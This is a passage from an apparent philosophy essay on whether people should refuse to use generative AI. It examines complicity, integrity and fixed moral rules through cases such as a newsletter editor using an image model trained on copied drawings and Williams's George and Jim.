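Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a definition that covers consumers more easily. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they say that complicity requires a contribution to someone else's wrong and comes in degrees. Their summary of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, since each is fully responsible for it. Someone who pardons a wrong that is entirely over may be less than complicit, because the pardon contributes nothing to it.

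A person meets Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions if she acts voluntarily and not by accident, and if she knows, or should know, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. Her contribution can be merely potential, meaning it would have been needed if events had gone a little differently. Tally's spare rifle would therefore count for them as well as for Kutz. The two accounts differ less over causes than over the helper's state of mind, since Kutz requires an intention to take part and Lepora and Goodin require only knowledge.

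On their view, the blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article about fertility treatment, lists more detailed factors behind the last three.

Suppose an AI company copied millions of drawings from the web without asking the illustrators, and trained an image model on them. Suppose also that this was wrong, though AI companies generally deny it. The editor of a village newsletter has read about the copying, and pays the company $10 a month to use the model to illustrate her newsletter.

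| Factor | What raises the degree of complicity | The newsletter editor |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Acting freely | High, since nobody makes her use the model |
| Knowledge | Knowing that one contributes, and to a wrong | Fairly high, since she has read about it |
| Centrality | The wrong depends heavily on the act | Very low, among millions of customers |
| Proximity | Few steps lie between the act and the wrong | Fairly high, since she pays the company directly |
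| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the contribution | Mixed: she can cancel but can't recall her money |
| Timing | The act comes early enough to help | None for the past copying, some for future copying |
| Frequency | Repeating the act | Moderate, since she pays every month |
| Planning | Helping to design the wrong | None |
| Responsiveness | Fitting one's acts to the wrongdoer's plans | Low |
| Shared purpose | Wanting the wrong done, and acting on that wish | None, since she wishes the company had asked |

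The editor is only slightly complicit. The engineer who wrote the copying program would score high on nearly every criterion. This difference gives some support to the policy of the Association for Human Mathematics, which requires members not to help AI companies but lets each member decide whether to use AI in research.

A high score on one factor doesn't always make up for a low score on another. Lepora and Goodin hold that someone who could not have known about the copying deserves no blame for contributing to it, however much she paid. Kingston (2019), in *Bad Goods*, thinks shoppers are often in a similar position. They know so little about supply chains and the effects of switching products that they typically don't have strong moral reasons to buy selectively. The editor's position is clearer than a laptop buyer's, since the company that copied the drawings also sells her the pictures.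 But she may still find it hard to learn whether a rival company behaved any better.

Lepora and Goodin also allow that a complicit act can be right overall. If the newsletter would close without its pictures, or if the editor needed them for a flood warning, her slight complicity might not be enough reason to refuse.

### Can a surplus purchase contribute?

Basing complicity on contribution seems to bring back the problem the refuser was trying to escape. Katz illustrates this with two imaginary shoppers. Aisha wants a dress from Bob's stall until Bob tells her that he owns the child slaves who sewed it. Carla finds a similar dress at Big Box, a national chain that buys from factories using child slaves. Bob might notice the loss of one sale, but Big Box wouldn't. If only Aisha's purchase counts as a contribution, she could avoid complicity by buying her slave-made dress at Big Box instead,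 which would be absurd.

Katz answers that an act can be a cause of a result even if the result would have happened without it. Suppose a measure needs three votes to pass and gets four. No single vote is necessary, because the other three would be enough. But each vote belongs to a group of three that is just large enough to pass the measure, and that group would not be enough without it. Philosophers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". If Big Box sells a million of the dresses a year but would keep stocking them as long as it sold 10,000, then Carla and any 9,999 other customers form such a group, so her purchase is a cause of Big Box's wrongdoing, though a superfluous one.

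This seems right, but the test shows only that Carla contributes. It doesn't show that her contribution is big enough to matter, and Katz accepts that it is tiny. Katz thinks we may have to look beyond outcomes to explain why she should avoid making it, and doubts that even then most such purchases would be wrong overall. The test also requires the wrongdoer to respond to sales at some level. If investors have already paid for an AI company's next round of copying, and the company will carry it out whatever its customers do, their subscriptions don't contribute to it.

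### Four ties to the same model

People who say that using the image model would make them complicit may mean different things. They may object to paying for a wrong, adding to demand for it, benefiting from it or expressing approval of it.

The editor's $10 can help pay for copying the next million drawings, though not for copying those the company already has. It may also be connected to the past wrong if we describe that wrong more broadly. Katz takes Bob's wrongful plan to be making money from the dresses, so Aisha would help it succeed by buying one, even though the slaves have already finished sewing. Similarly, an AI company that copied drawings in order to sell pictures achieves its aim only when customers pay, so if the wrong is the whole scheme and not just the copying, it is still going on.

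The editor pays nothing for a free account, but she still adds to demand. Lawford-Smith points out in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that consumers as a group cause sweatshop labour by being willing to buy what sweatshops make. An AI company can use its number of free users to attract investors and advertisers, and it may train its next model on what they type. But each picture uses some of the company's computing time, so a free user it never profits from may do it more harm than good. If the editor instead gets a copy of the model from a friend and runs it on her own computer, the company receives no money or data from her and doesn't know she exists.

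She would still benefit from the copying. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers companies that make higher profits because they use infrastructure that slaves built. He thinks they arguably commit a wrong by compounding the earlier one, but that calling this complicity can be misleading. Lepora and Goodin's definition would exclude it too, since nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already complete. Lawford-Smith likewise treats benefiting and complicity as separate sources of responsibility, and asks which is stronger.

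Having benefited from a wrong also seems to be a better reason for making amends than for abstaining. The illustrators gain nothing if the editor deletes the model, but they would gain if she commissioned a drawing or supported a fund to compensate them. Many people who have never used the model benefit from it too, including everyone who enjoys her newsletter, and it is hard to believe that they should all stop reading. The exception is when the illustrators themselves ask people not to use the model. They still have a claim against the company, and by using the model the editor would be disregarding their wishes about their own work.

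Expressing approval doesn't depend on money either, but it usually requires an audience. If the editor makes a picture at home and never shows it to anyone, she isn't telling anyone that the copying was acceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether approval alone is complicity. Lepora and Goodin require a contribution. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about services for drug users, explains that Gregory Mellema counts condoning a harm as complicity, along with enabling it and making it more likely.

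| How the editor uses the model | Pays for the wrong | Adds to demand | Benefits | Expresses approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Yes | Yes | Yes | If others know |
| Free account | No | Yes | Yes | If others know |
| Private copy on her own computer | No | Hardly | Yes | If others know |

Now suppose that the company reforms. It keeps selling the old model but trains new ones only on drawings it has licensed. The editor's money and custom still help the company, but no longer help it to copy anything without permission. If the wrong was only the copying, the benefit and perhaps the approval remain. But if other companies see that a firm can copy first, make a fortune and reform later, they have a reason to do the same. Kutz's point about approval that encourages repetition applies here, and it applies to paying as well. Customers can therefore still influence some consequences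 of a wrong after the company has stopped committing it.

### Chan on use and disclosure

Jonathan Chan's *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) argues mainly that using the technology signals demand for it and approval of it. Chan writes code in academia, where colleagues who use language models now outnumber those who don't. On Chan's account, AI companies track use much as advertisers track clicks, so every use, free or paid, gives them evidence that people want the product and adds to their power.

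Chan then describes a dilemma for anyone who shows machine-made work to other people. Hiding its origin would be disrespectful, since readers would look for an author's intentions where there were none, but "disclosure itself signals endorsement". Chan could not attach a personal philosophy of AI to every disclosure, and doesn't expect that others would follow it anyway. Chan has felt this pressure from colleagues. Whatever each of them thinks about AI, hearing that they all find it useful suggests that Chan might too. Chan calls this a "mass effect" and doesn't want to add to it, even by using a perfectly ethical model, because people who followed the example might end up paying a harmful company.

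Whether a disclosure signals endorsement depends on its readers and its wording. A caption saying a machine made a picture can serve as a warning, much as an allergen label does, and some readers will think less of the newsletter because of it. Chan's claim is more convincing about a small department, where colleagues respect one another's judgment and may take a disclosure as a recommendation.

The mass effect is a claim about making a difference, because it depends on how colleagues respond to an example. It may still be a better argument of that kind than one about subscriptions, since one researcher among twenty colleagues can plausibly influence somebody. But if we should avoid every harmless act that others might imitate badly, a moderate drinker should never order wine in company. Chan doesn't follow such a strict standard, and admits to consuming chocolate, coffee and cod despite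 ethical objections to them.

### Should a university restrict AI?

De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether arguments like these should lead a university to ban its students from using generative AI, or to restrict them heavily. De Fine Licht works at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and concentrates on a case for restriction that he had presented himself in an earlier article. He reconstructs it like this:

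1. A university has a strong moral reason to adopt a very restrictive policy on students' use of generative AI.
2. If a university has a strong moral reason to restrict something in this way, it has a strong *pro tanto* reason to do so, which means a reason that other considerations can outweigh.
3. So a university has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict students' use of generative AI heavily.

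He tries to support the first premise by citing AI's environmental damage, its exploitation of badly paid workers and its risks to students' privacy, and says that similar reasoning applies to data scraping. A critic who appeals to harms outside the university can argue either that the university's policy affects those harms, or that the university participates in them by allowing AI, whether or not its policy affects them.

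De Fine Licht rejects the argument that a university's ban would make a difference, because companies build general models for everybody and would keep building them whatever one university did. He calls a single university's contribution to the risk of climate change "effectively zero". Students might also use the tools in secret despite a ban. He accepts, however, that students' use might affect water consumption, that a famous university might influence others, and that universities acting together might push companies to treat workers better.

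His point about secret use is good, because a ban that students ignore reduces no harm. But he doesn't calculate the expected effect that he dismisses. He points out that training GPT-4 used as much energy as 2,000 American households, out of about 145 million. Like Blickhan, he gives a proportion where he needs an amount of harm. A university with 40,000 students also has a much larger expected effect than one subscriber. But it gives up more by restricting AI, so we can't tell from its size alone whether the harm prevented would outweigh what it gives up.

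De Fine Licht's first reply to the argument from participation is that exploitation is not inherent to AI. Companies could pay their workers properly, and a tool that someone else builds on a freely available model is further removed from the original wrong. This is true, but a university has to deal with companies as they are. If one supplier exploits people and another doesn't, his reply is a reason to refuse the first and buy from the second.

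De Fine Licht also suggests that a university can meet its responsibilities by using AI while pressing for better conditions. It could then consistently want every other university to act on the same principle. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a university that protests shares less of the company's purpose, but its licence fee still contributes as much as before. This approach might do more good overall than a ban, but it requires the university to keep up the pressure, and de Fine Licht concedes that many universities would probably fail to do so.

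Even if participation is wrong, he continues, a university may face a genuine dilemma, because restricting AI could put its students at a disadvantage. This reply accepts that taking part in a wrong is a reason against using AI, but adds a competing duty to students. Which consideration is stronger will vary between, say, programming and drawing courses.

His last argument is that the case for restriction proves too much. Making computers also damages the environment and exploits workers. If taking part in such harms were enough to rule out AI, it would also rule out computers, which a modern university could not function without.

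This refutes the view that participation in a wrong is always a decisive reason to abstain, but not the argument as de Fine Licht states it, because a pro tanto reason to restrict computers is compatible with a much stronger reason to keep them. A university that needs computers for nearly everything may be able to do without image models, but it would have to compare the two cases honestly. A person who refuses to use AI but replaces her laptop every two years would have to do the same.

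De Fine Licht therefore shows that participation in a wrong does not by itself justify a blanket ban, but it may still be a reason to refuse. He is also asking about an institution that makes rules for thousands of students. A lecturer who won't use AI herself doesn't put anyone else's education at risk, unless her students need her to teach them how to use it.

### Clean hands

Gardner starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Gardner is puzzled by how someone could be implicated in a wrong that will happen whatever she does. In his view, accomplices always contribute causally to the wrong by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. Help that has no effect is only a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

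If complicity didn't require a causal contribution, a critic could say that the refuser cares more about keeping her hands clean than about the victims. Gardner sympathises with the view that everybody has the same basic reason to prevent a wrong, whoever commits it. Someone who holds that view may find it self-indulgent to worry especially about one's own wrongs. The related charge that refusers seek an impossible purity raises the problem of where they should draw the line.

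But Gardner doesn't excuse people who say that the wrong would have happened anyway. When an arms dealer argues that somebody else would have sold the same weapons, Gardner replies that the dealer has added his own sales to the world's wrongs, and can't cancel them out with the sales a competitor would have made. The dealer could appeal to those other sales only if he had sold weapons in order to prevent them. By this reasoning, if an AI company spends the editor's fee on more copying, she can't defend herself by saying that another customer's $10 would have paid for the same copying. Gardner and Kutz disagree mainly about help that has no effect on the wrongdoer, such as a spare rifle that stays in its case and gives the killers no encouragement.

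Ordinary moral judgments also count against the idea that taking part in a wrong is harmless if the wrong would happen anyway. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a stone at a man called Chen. All the stones hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. Katz thinks that every thrower acted wrongly, and it is hard to disagree. If one of the crowd had put down her stone and walked away, few people would accuse her of caring too much about her own moral purity. She might have been thinking only about what she would be doing to Chen. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, in discussing Mellema, reaches a similar verdict on Red, who sells Pat the gun for a murder. Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife.

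These examples show that "they didn't need me" is a poor excuse, but they don't show that the editor's complicity is serious. The stone-throwers attack Chen themselves, and Red supplies the murder weapon. The editor copies nothing herself, and her $10 matters far less to the copying than the gun does to the murder.

Psychological research gives this appeal to ordinary morality only limited support. *Confronting Consumers' Complicity* studied people's reactions to sweatshop labour and found a pattern consistent with the theory that people can feel obliged to act on a problem they didn't help to cause, as long as they see that somebody clearly caused it. That fits badly with the view that responsibility always requires making a difference. But if people feel obliged even when they took no part in the wrong, their sense of obligation can't be evidence that taking part is what matters.

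## Refusing as a matter of integrity

Someone may refuse to take part in a wrong, even if her complicity would be slight, because taking part would go against everything she stands for. Philosophers discuss this reason as a matter of integrity, which means acting from and standing by the commitments that make up one's life and character. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made integrity central to the debate by using it against utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that measures results by people's happiness or well-being. His best-known example is a scientist who doesn't want to work on weapons.

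### George and Jim

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health rules out many posts. His wife has to work to support the family, they struggle to find care for their small children, and the strain is harming all of them, especially the children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare.

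The older chemist isn't keen on the research either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue it whatever George decides. If George declines, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research faster. The older chemist is offering to help partly because that man's zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. These details remove most of the practical reasons George might give for refusing, since he can't say that he would be slowing the work down or sparing his family anything.

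Williams's other example is Jim, a botanist on an expedition in South America. He walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, whom the captain has picked at random to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

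A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thinks the answer about George is wrong. He thinks the answer about Jim is probably right, but that it isn't obvious and that nobody could establish it by asking only the utilitarian's questions. He doesn't fully explain why the cases differ, but he suggests two possible reasons. Jim's objection to killing people may be largely an objection to their being dead, in which case it also counts in favour of shooting. The villagers are also standing in front of Jim, whereas the people George's work might harm are hypothetical or far away.

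Jim would also have to do a terrible thing only once, while George would have to work for the laboratory's success every day. Most people who refuse to build a technology are more like George in these respects. They are turning down a job, and no identifiable victim is begging them to take it.

### Answering for what other people do

Williams traces the utilitarian's advice to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. It holds that if someone knows that not acting will lead to a worse outcome than acting, and she chooses not to act, she is responsible for the worse outcome. Williams thinks consequentialists have to accept this doctrine because they compare outcomes regardless of whose actions produce them. George would then be as responsible for the weapons his rival developed as if he had developed them himself.

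Williams grants that Jim could save nineteen people, and that it would be outrageous for him to say the shooting was none of his business. But he points out that Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot. The captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Williams thinks it matters whose project the killing is, but he doesn't rely on the difference between doing something and letting it happen, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases.

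Williams uses "project" to mean anything a person pursues, from the basic necessities of life to the abolition of chemical warfare. He calls the projects people identify with most deeply their commitments. A utilitarian tries to satisfy everybody's projects as far as possible, so he counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one project among many, and the rival's plans as something George should frustrate. If the total favours the job, then for the utilitarian George should take it. George would have to act against a conviction he has built his life around because another chemist happens to be ambitious. The case for accepting would be weaker if the rival were lazy.

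Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of anyone. He calls the demand, "in the most literal sense, an attack on" George's integrity, meaning that it separates George from the convictions on which he acts.

### What kind of objection this is

Philosophers disagree about what Williams was trying to prove. Many readers take George and Jim to be counterexamples, in which the utilitarian gives bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) rejects this reading, since Williams mostly agrees with the utilitarian about Jim. On the encyclopedia's reading, he objects that nobody can make every decision from an impartial point of view, because a decision always belongs to a particular person. If everyone tried, there would no longer be separate people with aims of their own, only parts of one big agent.

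This is a strong claim, and people do sometimes take an impartial point of view, for example when they ask "How would you like it?" The encyclopedia suggests that Williams could accept this everyday impartiality while denying that anyone could live by the utilitarian kind.

Another possibility is that Williams thinks utilitarians ask too much, which would make George's case part of a wider dispute about how much sacrifice morality may demand. But almost any moral view requires people to set their commitments aside in an emergency, and Williams seems to agree when he discusses Jim.

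The objection is perhaps most persuasive as a claim about psychology. A committed person cares more about her own cause than about other people's projects, and she doesn't even consider some ways of betraying it. Someone who fully accepted utilitarianism would give her own projects no special weight and would be ready to drop any of them to increase total welfare, so she couldn't be committed to them in Williams's sense. A committed person might still give way under extreme pressure, but having to think about it would shake her, while a thorough utilitarian would treat the decision as an ordinary, if unpleasant, calculation.

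These readings support George in different ways. If utilitarians ask too much of him, he may refuse. If the objection is about psychology, it shows that he can't be a thorough utilitarian and stay committed to his cause, not that he is right to refuse. A utilitarian could reply that the world would be better off if people held their commitments more loosely.

### Counting integrity as a good

The simplest consequentialist reply is to count integrity among the consequences. George would be miserable in the laboratory, and his misery might outweigh the salary. Williams anticipated this reply, and answers that if taking the job is otherwise for the best, a utilitarian must think George's guilt about it rests on a mistake. He argues that utilitarians should give such feelings no weight. Otherwise they would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the presence of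 a harmless minority, and might end up recommending the minority's removal.

The reply is better if it counts what George's opposition may lead him to do over several decades, such as voting, marching and arguing against these weapons. A salary from the laboratory might gradually weaken that opposition, which is a real reason to refuse the job, although keeping a dangerous enough rival out of it would matter more. But anyone who treats integrity simply as a good to be increased has to say that George should give up his own whenever this would let two other chemists keep theirs. People who stand by their principles don't usually think of integrity this way.

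The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes a different reply as the most influential. If George were a convinced utilitarian, producing the best results would be his deepest commitment, and he would be acting on it by taking the job. He would lose his integrity only if somebody talked him into behaving like a utilitarian when he wasn't one. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians can't have integrity, at least if one commitment is enough for it. But it doesn't help the older chemist persuade the George of the story, who would still be acting against his beliefs if he took the job.

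### Railton's committed consequentialist

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) tries to show that a consequentialist can have real commitments to things other than good consequences. He describes John, who looks after his wife Anne with great care. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt, since she would have hoped that he did it for her sake.

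Railton compares John's problem with the "paradox of hedonism". A person who aims only at his own happiness may miss the friendships and causes that would have made him happiest, so he would do better to care about them for their own sake. He might still leave a marriage that had made him miserable for years. Railton doesn't think this makes his love a sham, because a commitment can be real even if something could override it. People are committed both to their spouses and to their children, for example, and when the two conflict, at least one commitment has to give way.

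The same idea applies to doing good. *The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone committed to leading a consequentialist life but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Such a person might hate chemical weapons and turn down the job without calculating the consequences. People with firm convictions may do more good over a lifetime than people who recalculate with every job offer. If so, a consequentialist can be glad that George is the kind of man who refuses, even if he was wrong to refuse this job.

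That praises George's character but doesn't justify his choice. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), Williams asks what the word "wrong" still means if we are glad that a man is disposed to act as he did and wouldn't want to bring anyone up differently. A consequentialist can coherently answer that a better outcome was available. But George can't use Railton's defence while he is deciding, because the older chemist has just told him what the better outcome is.

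Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem with consequentialist friendship lies less in the consequentialist's motives, where Railton puts it, than in the conditions under which he would keep a friend. We can say the same about causes. If George were the kind of consequentialist Railton describes, he would sincerely oppose chemical weapons. But he would stop acting on his opposition if it no longer did the most good, and the older chemist is telling him that it no longer does.

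*The Alienation Objection* also mentions utilitarians who count direct concern for particular people as part of the utilitarian motive. On this view, George's horror at what gas does to people is a utilitarian concern. But then it is also a reason for him to take the job and slow the research down.

### Commitments to bad causes

If integrity protected every deep commitment, it would protect fanatical ones too. A chemist who has devoted his life to poison gas might turn down a hospital job that would support his children, but nobody would think his devotion gave him any moral excuse.

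Elizabeth Ashford avoids this result with a stricter idea, objective integrity, which requires a person to have a firm grasp of her real moral obligations. It therefore does not protect a commitment to a bad project. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, adds that in the present state of the world these obligations are extremely demanding on any plausible view, including Williams's own. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* resists this conclusion and denies that a duty to rescue a particular person on the spot implies very demanding duties towards humanity in general. If that is right, it may help explain why Jim has less freedom to refuse than George.

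The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that objective integrity doesn't match how people ordinarily use the word. Someone may think the Pope is badly wrong about the role of women in the Church and still call him a man of integrity. A milder condition is that other people can find the commitment intelligible and defensible, even if they don't share it. The poison-gas enthusiast fails this test. George passes, as would a programmer who won't use AI because companies trained it on other people's work without permission, and a colleague who builds AI because she expects it to cure diseases.

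On Ashford's stricter condition, integrity can't help us decide what George should do, because we would have to know whether he ought to take the job before we could say which choice showed objective integrity. The milder condition is more useful to refusers because it can give George some protection even if he is mistaken about the research.

### Is the refuser thinking about himself?

A critic may say that George is putting his own virtue ahead of other people's welfare. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence, and argues that it is about the refuser's motive. A self-indulgent person cares less about other people than about being someone who cares about them. Williams contrasts a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who wants to see himself as a great Tristan, her lover in the medieval legend.

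Utilitarians can have this fault too. A man might abandon a dependent for the sake of the general welfare mainly because he likes to think of himself as a benefactor. A person who dies bravely doing what he takes to be his duty isn't self-indulgent just because more people would have been better off if he had stayed at home.

Williams's answer lets us test a refusal by asking whether the refuser is thinking about the wrong or about himself. George fails if he is thinking mostly about how principled he is, rather than about people choking on gas. We may not be able to tell from what he says, since "I couldn't live with myself" could express either thought. It may help to imagine that the laboratory burns down the night before he is due to answer. He will be relieved if he cares about the weapons, but if he is disappointed to have lost his chance to refuse, the critic has a point.

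Some refusers say that evil may come into the world, but "not through me", which is close to the Solzhenitsyn remark that puzzled Gardner. Williams thinks these words don't express any motive in themselves. The speaker may fear contamination, be too proud to let other people force him to act, or simply hate what they want him to do, and only some of these motives are suspect.

For a similar reason, Williams denies that integrity is a virtue, although he admires it. Generous people characteristically want to help, but people with integrity have no comparable desire beyond what they already care about. If George refused for the sake of his integrity, he would be thinking about himself. Strictly speaking, then, his reason for refusing is what the weapons do to people rather than integrity, and he shows integrity by acting on that reason.

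Williams also thinks that someone who loses a lot by refusing is less likely to be self-indulgent, though the loss doesn't prove he is sincere. In George's case the loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it falls on his wife and children, and his wife doesn't share his objection.

All this can clear George of vanity without showing that he is right. A critic can set his motives aside and still object that his refusal leaves his children worse off and will probably bring the weapons sooner.

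### Standing for something in front of others

On Williams's account, George could act with integrity by keeping to his conviction and turning down the job, even if he told the older chemist that his health wasn't up to it. That wouldn't be enough for the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who argued in 1995 that integrity is a social virtue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks that having integrity means standing up for one's best judgment among people who are all trying to find out what is worth doing. Someone who hides her views, takes them back under pressure or sells them for a reward isn't treating her judgment as one that should matter to others. On her view, then, George should give the older chemist his real reason.

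Calhoun's account helps explain why people who refuse a technology so often announce it. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics make their promises in public, and Balaam and Chan both published their reasons for not using AI. If they had cared only about their own conduct, they could have abstained quietly. On Calhoun's view, they are offering their judgment to others who face the same choice. A refuser can do this even if the technology goes ahead as before, so the inefficacy objection doesn't make her refusal pointless.

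But people can also speak up without refusing. George could take the job and tell everyone that he was doing it to slow the research down. He would not be hiding his judgment or giving it up for personal gain, though he might soon lose the job. Calhoun's account therefore gives him a strong reason to be open about his views and a weaker one to turn down the work.

Calhoun can also explain what is wrong with fanatics, who seem to have plenty of integrity if it only means sticking to one's commitments. She thinks they lack proper respect for other people's judgment. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to say what proper respect involves, since some of the people we most admire for their integrity refused to recant under enormous pressure. A refuser who explains her reasons and listens to the replies surely comes closer to it than one who only denounces her colleagues, even if neither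 changes her mind.

### George and the man who takes the job

When Williams says that the utilitarian is wrong about George, he could mean that George ought to refuse, or only that he doesn't have to accept. His argument better supports the weaker claim. It concerns what George would be doing to himself by acting against a conviction so central to his life. Even people who see nothing wrong with the research, such as his wife, can recognise that as a good reason to let him refuse.

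The political philosopher Cécile Laborde proposes similar grounds for exempting people from laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The claimant must be sincere, and the exemption must be compatible with other people's basic rights. George seems to meet both conditions, since nobody has a right to his work on weapons. But a permission based on integrity has limits. Twenty people are about to die and all of them are begging Jim to shoot, so he can't excuse himself just by saying that killing goes against everything he stands for.

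A duty to refuse is much harder to base on integrity, because a person's integrity depends on what she already cares about. George's rival has no scruples about the research, so he doesn't betray his values by doing it. He may even show integrity if he sincerely believes that the weapons will protect his country. If integrity were the only source of the duty, George could escape it by ceasing to care, and chemists without scruples about the research would have no duty to refuse it.

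Appeals to integrity also have difficulty explaining blame. We might accuse the older chemist of lacking integrity because he dislikes this kind of research but still helps the laboratory find staff. We can't accuse the eager rival of this, yet if the research is wrong, his enthusiasm hardly makes him less blameworthy. George can't appeal to his own deepest commitments to criticise the rival. He has to argue that nobody should help make such weapons, including people who feel no reluctance.

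## Refusing by a fixed rule, and where the line is drawn

George needed a reason against weapons research that would also apply to his rival, who felt no reluctance about it. A moral rule can supply one, because it applies to people whether or not they care about it. Many refusers also treat their rule as fixed, so they refuse every time without asking whether a particular use would do any harm. Suppose the newsletter editor has decided never to use the image model. One evening her illustrator is ill, the newsletter goes out in the morning, and a single machine-made picture would have no measurable effect, but she still won't make one. If that is reasonable, she must have a good reason to settle the question in advance.

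### What if everyone did that?

The most familiar reason for a fixed rule is that it would be bad if everyone made exceptions. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant turned a version of this thought into a test. A person states the policy behind her act, which Kant calls a maxim, and imagines that everyone follows it. She then asks whether she could still carry out her plan, and whether she could want to live in such a world. In Kant's best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get his loan.

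An AI company that takes any drawing it finds online seems to fail the test in a similar way. It relies on illustrators to keep posting their work, and they might stop if everyone took it without asking. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026), one artist reports having already stopped and now sharing art only from person to person.

But the editor doesn't copy anything. If her maxim is "I will use any lawful tool that saves me an evening", everyone could follow it. If it is "I will use pictures that depend on other people's work, taken without their consent, when this saves me an evening", she may find it harder to want everyone to follow it, especially if she draws too. The same act can pass Kant's test under one description and fail under another, and Kantians still argue about how to choose the right description. It would at least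 be dishonest to leave the copying out of her maxim just to get the answer she wants.

Rule consequentialists also imagine everyone following a policy, but they ask how good the results would be. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would have the greatest expected value. To internalise a rule is to be disposed to follow it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism*, Hooker suggests imagining that about 90% of each new generation accept the code, because if everyone accepted and followed it, it would need no rules for dealing with people who break it.

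The burden of teaching the rules counts too. In an invented example from the entry, a simple code has a value of *n* once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding one has a value of *n* + 5. Teaching subtracts 1 from the value of the simple code and 7 from that of the complicated one. The simple code is therefore better, with a net value of *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2.

A total ban on generative AI would be easy to teach, but everyone would lose whatever good the technology does. A rule such as "don't use a tool whose maker takes people's work without asking, if you can manage without it" is nearly as simple, and people would lose much less by following it. Hooker doesn't discuss AI, and a person who thinks the copying is harmless would choose a different rule. So rule consequentialism can support the editor's refusal only if she is right about what would happen if nearly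 everyone accepted her rule.

### Why not judge each case?

Even consequentialists who judge acts one by one rarely want people to calculate the results of every choice. Hooker gives several reasons. People often don't know what their options are or how likely each result is, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision justifies. A commuter who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles, and loses 45 minutes a day by walking in the meantime, would have done better to buy either. People also make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and tend to underestimate the harm that the choice they prefer will do to others.

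The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made this the basis of a theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow firm, fairly simple principles and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they use their knowledge of the consequences to decide which principles to have. Hare imagines an archangel who knows everything and has no biases, and who could safely think at the critical level all the time. Human beings should usually do so only when they have the time and calm to do it well. On this view, the editor should choose her rule when she is calm and has time to think, and not reopen the question late at night with a page to fill.

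Some invented numbers show when a fixed rule works. Suppose the editor feels tempted to use the image model 100 times over several years. Using it would do 10 points of net good on five of those occasions and 3 points of net harm on each of the other 95. A perfect judge would use it five times and gain 50 points. But the editor, who is often tired, talks herself into using it 30 times, including the five good ones. She gains 50 points and loses 75, so she would have done better never to use it. If she had made 16 or fewer mistakes instead of 25, judging each case would have been the better policy.

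Hare's argument for a fixed rule therefore depends on how badly a person judges individual cases. Refusers can also be biased towards refusing. Someone who has told all her friends that she never uses AI may find it hard to admit that it would help a neighbour fill in a form. Hare's reasoning doesn't by itself favour abstaining either. After thinking calmly about the consequences, the editor might adopt an equally firm rule to use the model only in emergencies, or to use it whenever she likes.

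A fixed rule also lets other people rely on her. Hooker argues that if everyone would lie or steal whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, people would trust each other much less and spend a lot of effort protecting themselves. His encyclopedia entry calls this point more controversial than the others, since some philosophers think trust would survive. The argument has some force for public refusals. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics tell their collaborators that they won't publish machine-written text, and a co-author can't count on this if a member drops the promise whenever she thinks of a good reason to.

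Someone who has committed to avoiding a technology has a reason to keep that commitment if others rely on it. Their reliance doesn't show that she should have made the commitment, or rule out uses that nobody expected her to avoid. A mathematician whose only promise was to write her own papers doesn't let her co-author down by asking a chatbot for a recipe.

### The charge of rule worship

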